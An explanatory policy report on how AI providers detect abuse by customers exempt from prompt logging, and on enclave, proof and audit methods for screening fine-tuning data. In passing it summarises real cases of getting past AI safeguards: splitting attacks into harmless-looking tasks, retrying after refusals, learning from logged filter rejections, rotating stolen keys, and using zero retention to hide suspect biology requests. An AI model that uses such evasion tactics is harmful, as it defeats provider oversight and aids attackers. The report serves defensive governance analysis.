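### How do companies find attacks?

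Threat reports give many examples of why investigations matter. They provide less evidence that an investigator needs a complete store of prompts.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The hackers claimed to work for security firms and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out how far the campaign extended, banned accounts and warned victims.

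Anthropic doesn't say whether it used stored prompts to detect or investigate the campaign. It based some findings on the pace and size of the requests. The group's software sometimes sent several per second, and far more data went in than text came out. These measurements helped Anthropic conclude that AI was doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A provider could make the same measurements with only metadata, such as each request's time, size and account, but metadata wouldn't have revealed the hackers' cover story.

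*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes another case in which metadata was important. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and other companies confirmed some of its findings. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing.

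Anthropic also recognised the campaign by its repeated prompts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Software has to read prompts to notice this repetition, but it could then keep only labels, as Amazon does for most models on Bedrock. Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept the text.

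Some investigations begin with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. It found a campaign posting fake grassroots messages in Kenya after OpenAI reported suspicious activity by repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. A tip is much less useful if the suspect's account is exempt from record-keeping, because the provider may find the account but has no past conversations to examine.

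These reports can't show what share of attacks a company would miss without stored text. Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, not a representative sample, and often attributes a discovery only to "internal investigations".

### An investigation that left the content closed

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry without reading any of the unit's content. Journalists had reported that an Israeli military unit used Azure to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) names the unit in those reports as Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence.

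In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the company investigated by reviewing its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. The records supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, including details about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft announced its decision seven weeks after The Guardian published the allegations.

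The case shows that a provider can enforce its rules while keeping a promise not to read customer data, though Microsoft needed outside help to do so. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

This method would probably work less well for a tuned model. A government department that stores vast amounts of data leaves behind invoices and correspondence with Microsoft's staff. A small company with a tuned model might leave only a monthly bill, which would look much the same whether the model wrote malware or discharge letters. Journalists are also less likely to investigate a small company.

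### Appeals and better classifiers

A customer can still appeal, but the customer chooses which evidence to send, as with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Without storing the text, the provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each flagged request and use it to check that the customer had sent the original. The fingerprint wouldn't match a copy with the names removed.

The provider could also rerun a disputed prompt on the tuned model. If it produces a harmless draft letter, that supports the hospital's account, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

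Classifiers improve when their makers can study mistakes. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved the classifiers it uses to detect hacking. It later found that Claude had refused to write a report for Chinese police surveillance but complied when the user tried again. Anthropic is using this failure to improve its safeguards and training. If this happened in an exempt account, Anthropic would probably not learn how the user had succeeded.

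An exemption can also distort what a company learns about attackers in general. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted real attacks using a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They found reason to doubt that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk. A study like this can include only attacks the company knows about in some detail, so it will tend to miss attacks from exempt accounts.

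Keeping no records also has drawbacks for honest customers. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, and a classifier that wrongly flags the hospital's notes will keep doing so unless somebody corrects it. The hospital could help by sending the provider invented notes that cause the same false alarm. This would be particularly useful for tuned models, because a classifier built for ordinary outputs may misclassify their unusual ones.

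### The case for exempting vetted customers

Vetting makes some kinds of abuse less likely. Microsoft makes applicants for its exemption attest to a specific use. It designed the option for sensitive work "where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low", according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against hackers. A company with a known address, a contract and a reputation has more to lose than an anonymous user. Many attackers in Anthropic's September report used fake or free accounts and would have little chance of passing such a check.

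Real-time checks also continue. Using their own logs, the hospital's staff are better placed than a Microsoft reviewer to judge whether a strange request came from a doctor with an unusual patient. The contract can require the hospital to investigate flagged requests and report what it finds.

Stored prompts are also valuable to thieves. Anthropic describes hackers who broke into a software provider and took about 200 customers' data. It also found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, so there is a market for such logs. A provider that stores prompts for thousands of hospitals and law firms would be an attractive target.

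Moving logs to the customer doesn't remove the danger of theft. The hackers in Anthropic's report stole API keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's. A small clinic may be worse at protecting a log than Microsoft is, though a thief who broke in would get only that clinic's data.

Refusing exemptions could also push customers towards less monitored alternatives. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) quotes the security chief of Abridge, a healthcare AI company, telling OpenAI that protecting patient data is "fundamental to earning the trust of clinicians and patients". A hospital that can't get enough confidentiality from a provider may tune an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider checks anything. That is fairly safe if the hospital is honest, so this argument for exemptions is mainly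 about lost business. A malicious customer can tune an open-weight model itself whether or not providers grant exemptions.

### Stolen keys, insiders and resellers

Vetting a customer doesn't vet everyone who uses its account, as Anthropic's stolen-key cases showed. Microsoft's lawsuit concerns a group of key thieves it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected publicly exposed customer credentials, used them to enter accounts, and sold access. People using that access made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

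In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service were being used to produce prohibited content, and its investigation showed that the keys had been stolen. They belonged to several customers, including American companies. Microsoft restricted the service to customers who met its eligibility criteria, so the victims should already have passed some vetting, but that vetting didn't cover the thieves. Microsoft doesn't say whether stored prompts led to the discovery or whether any victim was exempt from prompt storage.

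Storm-2139 also kept better records than Microsoft would have had for an exempt account. Its software showed users when Azure had rejected a prompt, and its server logged the filter's results. Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get around the safeguards. If a provider stores nothing, attackers can get past even a good filter, because they learn much more from their attempts than the provider does.

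Anthropic found that hackers had used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking hacker switched between keys so that his traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A customer with good logs might notice unfamiliar requests, but one that keeps no logs would have only its bill as evidence.

Microsoft can vet a hospital, but not every employee who uses the hospital's letter-drafting tool. All their requests may arrive under the same key, so the hospital's logs are more useful than Microsoft's for identifying an employee who misuses the tool. But if that employee runs the tool and can edit the hospital's logs, Microsoft's copy would be the only independent record.

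Resellers are the hardest case because they may not want to stop abuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service "to hide content".

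This case is the clearest public example of someone using zero retention to conceal suspect work, although Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. It is also evidence that real-time checks still help, because a blocked request started the investigation. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service, and Anthropic doesn't say how much its investigators learned from stored text.

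After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept using Claude through partners that offered zero retention. The developers also changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. A contract making this platform responsible for monitoring its users would have been useless.

Providers should therefore treat a hospital drafting its own letters differently from a company that resells access. A reseller could qualify for an exemption only if it identified its users, gave each a separate label visible to the provider, and kept logs that an independent auditor could inspect. Those conditions would make it easier to suspend one user without cutting off the rest, though they would not stop a determined liar.

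### How common is abuse in exempt accounts?

There appears to be no public figure for the rate of abuse among exempt customers. Anthropic's September report includes the chikungunya platform but gives no such rate, and neither does Microsoft's complaint. A lack of reported cases wouldn't show that abuse is rare, since providers can examine these accounts least.

It is hard to choose a sensible policy without knowing how many deployments are abusive. In the invented example, 10 of the 10,000 deployments were. If only one were abusive, about one flag in a hundred would be correct, and suspending flagged customers would be hard to justify. Ignoring flags would be reckless if 100 were abusive, because about half the flags would be correct.

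Providers could publish how many customers are exempt and how often their classifiers flag them without revealing any customer data. But these counts alone can't measure rare abuse. In the example, the classifier flags 1.09% of deployments. If its false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, this suggests about 10 abusers, but if the rate is 1.1%, there could be none.

To get a useful estimate, someone would have to check a sample of the flags. Customers could do this themselves and report what they found, but the result would probably be too low, because an abusive customer would report that nothing was wrong.

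## Can a provider check data that its staff cannot read?

A provider can largely check data that its staff cannot read if the checks run in confidential computing hardware, whose protected memory is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. The letters go in encrypted, software inside the hardware screens them and tunes the model, and a pass or fail comes out. Companies already sell fine-tuning in such hardware, and one of them also uses it to screen chats. No company appears to sell fine-tuning and screening together in this hardware for a closed model such as GPT-4.1.

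### The hospital's letters, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of memory that hides the letters from the host while the training program works on them. The processor encrypts this memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives. Most training happens on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them too, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs support this.

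The provider first publishes the program that will screen the file, train the model and test the result. The hospital, or an expert it hires, reads the program and computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line.

When the enclave starts, the chips compute a fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it, producing an attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each GPU signs with a private key that is fixed at the factory and that no software can read. A verification service compares the attestations from the GPU and the processor with known good values. The hospital then checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved.

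The hospital's key service sends the enclave the key to the letters only if the enclave has the right attestation. Until then, the host holds only encrypted text. The model developer releases the base model's weights in the same way, because it doesn't want the host or the hospital to copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes key services that follow this rule.

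The program then scans the letters, stops if they fail, and otherwise trains the adapter and tests the tuned model. It could do much more than Microsoft's two checks. For example, the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built could run inside an enclave with access to both the training data and the models. Its report could stay inside too, since it may quote letters. The agent's language model would also have to run inside, because sending letters to an outside model would disclose them.

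Only the verdict leaves the enclave in readable form, much as Microsoft keeps only the result of its own checks. The adapter and its checkpoints leave encrypted with a key that only another attested enclave can obtain. Without this encryption, an employee could copy the adapter and try to extract memorised letters from it.

The tuned model then runs in the second enclave. The hospital's software checks the attestation each time it connects and sends patients' notes only if the check succeeds. Google Cloud has published software for such connections. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a similar service from a model developer, in which Intel's attestation service is the independent checker.

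### What each side still has to trust

The hospital now has to trust the companies that make the chips, whoever reviewed the program, and the service that holds the hospital's key, rather than every engineer with access to the host's machines. If the host runs the key service and its staff can change the rule for releasing the key, the hospital has gained very little.

The provider has to trust the same chips with its weights. In return, it knows that the customer can't skip the screening, because removing it would change the program's fingerprint and the developer's key service would not release the model.

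The provider can still switch off the machines. It can also see the size of the file, how long training took and how many tokens to bill.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the customer's ability to inspect the software as optional, but they point out that without it, the customer has to trust the model's owner as well as the host. Amazon's customers are in roughly that position with Mantle, because they apparently can't check its attestations.

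### What already runs in protected hardware

Tinfoil (2026), a company that rents out enclaves, describes a customer, Workshop Labs, that is using them to build a private system for fine-tuning and inference. Workshop Labs' customers send it sensitive data to tune leading open-weight models. One of these models was Kimi K2-Thinking, which has about a trillion weights, so model size is no longer a serious obstacle to fine-tuning in enclaves.

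Phala's *Private Training* advertises LoRA tuning on protected Intel processors with NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs. According to Phala, each data owner encrypts its file so that only a software build the owner has reviewed can decrypt it. The build's fingerprint covers the training script and settings. The customer also gets a signed record linking the code, data and tuned model, which it can show to a regulator. The record would show which file the hospital used, but not that the file was harmless.

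There is also a good precedent for testing a closed model this way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave, without the evaluators seeing the weights or Google seeing the test prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, running on a single H100.

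In the pilot, Google kept its model secret and the evaluators kept their data secret, as the developer and the hospital would in hosted fine-tuning. MINT Research warns that hardware encryption alone isn't enough to protect both sides, because an enclave is designed to protect one user from an untrustworthy cloud. The pilot added software called PySyft, which handled the submission and approval of each side's code before it ran. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier test in 2024, when Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Two years later, the method worked with a secret model and secret data, though the model was one of Google's smallest.

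The closest working example of a verdict-only safety check is in Tinfoil's chat service, where a safeguard model in the enclave reads the main model's responses. If it finds a violation, a flag and the conversation's ID leave the enclave, according to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*. The text and the type of violation stay inside. But Tinfoil doesn't apply these safeguards to its containers, the product Workshop Labs uses to fine-tune models.

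Developers of closed models have focused on inference. Anthropic's 2025 design with Pattern Labs explicitly excludes fine-tuning, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as research. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also cover prompts and outputs, not training files.

### The cost of training in an enclave

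*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) compares the same training jobs with confidential computing on and off. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which has no reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

| Model | Method | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, on eight H200 GPUs | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, on eight H200 GPUs | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
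| Llama 3.3 70B, on eight B300 GPUs | LoRA | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, on eight B300 GPUs | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting data and commands as they pass between chips. LoRA, the method Microsoft uses, does less arithmetic in each step but needs much of the same communication, so encryption slows it down more.

At these rates, a two-hour LoRA job would take almost three hours. The average job in the auditing study cost $120, so if the price rose in proportion to machine time, the protection would add $50 to $60. That would be a small expense for a hospital running a single job, but a provider running thousands of jobs would need more machines.

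In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a smaller slowdown. Training steps took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for one with about 43 billion that uses only some of its weights at a time. A lower-precision number format, which normally saves time, raised the slowdown to 24%. Asad and Grunseid don't report a LoRA run, so the higher figures are the better guide for the hospital.

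Both studies used single machines with up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid note that the protection blocks the usual fast route between GPUs in different machines. A provider might need that route to train its largest models in enclaves, though not to train a small adapter.

### The cost of using the tuned model

Inference can be protected with much less slowdown, but only with suitable software. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. NVIDIA's own tests of a model with 397 billion weights found losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, although its headline claim is 98% of normal performance. Chrapek and Copik (2025) had measured losses of 4% to 8% on the older H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

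Verma and Drean found that delays between output tokens rose by about 1% to more than 100%. The largest increases came from software that hadn't been adapted to enclaves and was handling few requests at once. A small clinic with its own lightly used machine could easily see increases that large. Its draft letters would then take twice as long to appear, which a doctor might still accept.

### Holes in the hardware

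This protection depends on the security of the chips, and researchers keep breaking it. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported an attack that defeated the latest protected memory from Intel and AMD. It also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on those processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud host has to every machine it owns. The chipmakers treat physical attacks as outside what their products protect against.

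In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious host use software alone to read and change protected memory on AMD processors. The host could also forge the attestation, so a hospital relying on it would have sent its key to a machine that only appeared to be safe.

In September 2026, The Hacker News reported another attack on both Intel and AMD, and two more flaws in AMD's server processors. AMD dated its first fixes for the two flaws August 12 and planned the remaining server firmware for November and December. A hospital uploading letters in December should ask whether its host has installed the fixes.

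These findings matter most to a customer that thinks the host itself might attack it. A customer worried about a curious employee or a forgotten log still gets a lot of protection, because reading the file would take a deliberate attack. Tinfoil includes the firmware version in its attestation, so a customer's software can refuse to connect to a machine with a known flaw.

The hospital can also limit the damage by withdrawing its key as soon as training ends. Then, if the host has kept the encrypted file and someone finds a new way to forge attestations a year later, the key service will reject the forged request.

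### Classifiers that the customer can't read

A provider may be willing to publish its training program but not its safety classifier, because attackers could practise against a public copy. The hospital would then be approving a program with a part it can't inspect.

Keeping the classifier secret poses less risk if the rest of the program is public and restricts what the classifier can output. A classifier is mostly a file of weights. Public code can load those weights, run them on the letters, and allow only one yes or no to leave the enclave. Even a classifier built to spy on the hospital could then send out only that one answer. An independent auditor could also examine the classifier to check that it detects malware and not, say, the names of politicians.

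Updates create a similar difficulty, because any change to the program changes its fingerprint and the hospital has to approve it again. If the hospital approves every update automatically, it has to trust the provider again, but the provider can't respond quickly to a new kind of attack if each review takes a month. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems for OpenAI's work in this area.

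Tinfoil records the fingerprint of every software version in a public log. The log doesn't prove that an update is harmless, but it makes it very hard to give one customer a special version without leaving evidence. A provider could also change its classifier weights often while keeping the code around them fixed. The hospital would then need to review only the code, but each new classifier would test its data for something different.

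### How much can a verdict give away?

One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It usually reveals less. If 1% of files fail the screening, the average verdict carries

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how sensitive it is. "Does any letter show that this politician has HIV?" has a one-bit answer. A customer therefore has to care about which questions the provider can ask, as well as how many.

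A series of k yes-or-no answers can come out in 2ᵏ different ways, so it can reveal up to k bits. A provider that can choose each question after seeing the previous answer can reach that limit by halving the remaining possibilities each time. Fifteen answers would be enough to find one particular letter among 20,000, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. Another 38 answers could spell out an eight-letter surname.

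The defence against such leaks is to set the checks before the hospital releases its key and limit how often the provider can run them. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories. If a separate pass or fail result for each category left the enclave, the provider could learn up to 13 bits per test, instead of one bit from an overall result. Rerunning the screening with an updated classifier counts as another check, so the program should allow only a few reruns per file and record each one for the hospital.

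Information can also leak through things other than the program's answer. If the program takes longer on letters it flags as suspicious, the host can learn something about them by timing it. The program can avoid this by always taking the same time, but then every job takes as long as the slowest one.

Limiting the number of attempts also helps the provider, because an attacker can learn from verdicts too.

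### Mistakes that nobody may inspect

Suppose the screening rejects the psychiatric ward's letters. Nobody at the provider can open the file to settle the matter, whatever permission they have.

The enclave could write a detailed report and encrypt it so that only the hospital can read it. The hospital could then remove the letters that caused the problem, or send the provider a few of them with the names taken out. An attacker would get the same helpful report, so the provider might reserve it for customers it has vetted.

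A better auditor would reduce the need for appeals. Egler and colleagues tried repeated audits, which raised no false alarms in their tests. These audits could run inside the enclave for perhaps $10 or $20 per job, and the provider could reserve them for files that fail a cheaper first check.

Software faults are harder to deal with. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools for tracing a program's work on the GPU switch off in protected mode, because their output could reveal the data. To find out why a job crashed, an engineer would have to reproduce the crash with invented letters.

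A faulty check could also pass everything for months, as happened when a wrong setting left Anthropic's data-labelling traffic without some of its classifiers. The provider can guard against this by regularly sending its own harmful files through the enclave and confirming that the check rejects them. But if it finds a fault, it can rescreen earlier customers' files only if those customers kept them and agree to it.

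### Proofs instead of protected chips

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without showing the data behind it. The hospital would publish a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the hospital to one exact file. It would then run an agreed classifier over the file on its own machine and produce a proof that every letter passed. The provider could check the proof quickly and would learn nothing else about the letters. The method relies on mathematics, so a flaw in a chip's protected memory doesn't undermine it.

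Producing the proof is extremely slow. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI safety research institute MIRI, puts the slowdown for inference at several orders of magnitude. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes per letter, proving the results of a classifier that size for 20,000 letters, one at a time, would take about 200 days.

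Proving that training was done correctly is harder still. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a system that took 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with only 10 million weights, using 16 examples per step. Three passes over the hospital's letters would take 3,750 steps, or 39 days. A newer system, *zkLoRA* (2025), produces proofs for LoRA tuning and has handled models with up to 13 billion weights, but no large provider is known to use it.

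Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, and although they can show that a customer's data passed a check, the provider still has to read the data to train on it. They therefore protect training data only if the customer does the training, which a developer of closed models won't allow. They could still be useful alongside an enclave, for example to prove that the file the enclave received is the one an auditor approved.

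Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a less demanding kind of evidence in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer gives the verifier the data in the order it was used, the code and a series of checkpoints. Because a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, the verifier tests each checkpoint on the batch that supposedly came just before it. If the checkpoint shows no such improvement, the record is probably false.

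The method has been tested on language models with up to about a billion weights. It needs no special cryptography, but the verifier has to see the data, and a trainer could still add a few extra examples undetected. This is a serious gap, because ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The method is better suited to a regulator checking a developer than to the hospital, whose provider runs the training and already knows which file it used.

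### Keeping the letters at the hospital

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) describes a way to fine-tune a model without uploading the customer's data. The developer sends the customer a few of the model's first and last layers, plus a compressed stand-in for the layers between them. The customer trains the first and last layers on its own machines, using the stand-in to approximate the rest of the model, and sends them back. The developer then puts them into the full model.

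The largest model tested had 7.1 billion weights. Results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, and training could be up to 6.5 times faster because the stand-in is smaller. The stand-in is also a partial copy of the developer's model, so improving it gives the customer better results but reveals more of the developer's work. That may explain why none of the four large providers describes offering this method.

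Offsite-tuning gives the strongest protection for the training file, since the provider never holds even an encrypted copy. The provider can still read the returned layers, though, and these can contain memorised text. The provider also cannot scan the training data. It can test the tuned model and examine the changes to its weights, but Egler's agent did much worse without the training data. A dishonest customer could also alter the layers by hand before returning them, so even a clean training file would not show that the layers are safe.

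### Letting somebody else do the screening

In the simplest version, the hospital runs the provider's classifier itself and reports the result. This would help an honest hospital learn of problems early, but a dishonest customer would report a pass whatever the result. Running the classifier in an enclave on the customer's premises would fix this, because the chip would sign the result. But many attacks on enclaves need physical access, which the customer would then have, so the provider would be taking a real risk with a customer it doesn't trust.

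An independent auditor could read the letters and tell the provider only whether they passed. The hospital would have to trust one more outsider, but it could choose a firm with medical staff and bind it to secrecy under German law. The auditor could also settle false alarms, which an enclave can't do by itself.

Human auditors can't read everything, since 20,000 letters at two minutes each would take 667 hours. A random sample of 400 would take about 13 hours and would almost certainly reveal a problem that affected 1% of the file. If only ten letters were harmful, the sample would miss all of them 82% of the time. Ten harmful examples among 20,000 harmless ones would probably do less damage than the same ten alone, but software should still scan the whole file first.

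An auditor can also bring its own tests to an enclave. In what Tinfoil (2026) calls a verifiable clean room, the auditor supplies the evaluation, the lab supplies the weights, and both get proof of what ran. Tinfoil reports that the policy group Pour Demain used its machines to examine a model with 744 billion weights without access to the weights themselves. The same arrangement would let an auditor test the hospital's tuned model without seeing the letters.

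### Watching use in aggregate

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, covers only how people use a model. One AI model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. Another model describes each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small, and analysts see only the remaining descriptions. In its first large study, Anthropic applied Clio to a million Claude conversations. It has also used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam.

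For the hospital's tuned model, a summary like this might be the single line "drafting discharge letters from clinical notes". That would be good evidence that the customer is using the model as it said it would, and it would reveal almost nothing about a patient. But the minimum group size that protects patients also makes a lone attacker harder to detect, because twenty requests from a thief with the hospital's key could easily go unnoticed among thousands of letters.

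Clio also needs software to read the conversations, and someone has to store them until there are enough to group. A customer with zero data retention would have to store them itself or let an enclave do so.

### What a customer can buy

| Design | Keeps the training data from the provider's staff? | Protects later use? | Largest demonstration | On sale for fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in an enclave | Yes | Yes, if the tuned model also runs in one | About a trillion weights | Yes, for open-weight models |
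| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only if the customer does the training | No | 13 billion weights | No |
| Offsite-tuning | Yes, though returned layers may leak | No | 7.1 billion weights | No |
| Independent auditor | Only during screening | No | 744 billion weights, for tests in an enclave | Not as a standard product |
| Safety flags from an enclave | No | Yes | In use in Tinfoil's chat service | No |
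| Clio-style summaries | No | Partly | A million conversations | No |

A hospital can therefore get confidential fine-tuning today if it uses an open-weight model and first signs a suitable contract. Tinfoil, for example, doesn't accept American patient data without a written agreement that covers it.

These products meet the customer's need for confidentiality much better than the provider's need for inspection. Phala advertises sealed data and a signed record, but not a check for harmful examples, and Tinfoil leaves its container customers responsible for what they run. The lack of screening reduces safety little for an open-weight model, because a malicious customer could tune the same model on their own hardware. A closed model would need the screening built in, and its developer would have to put the weights in an enclave and write the program that checks the customer's file.
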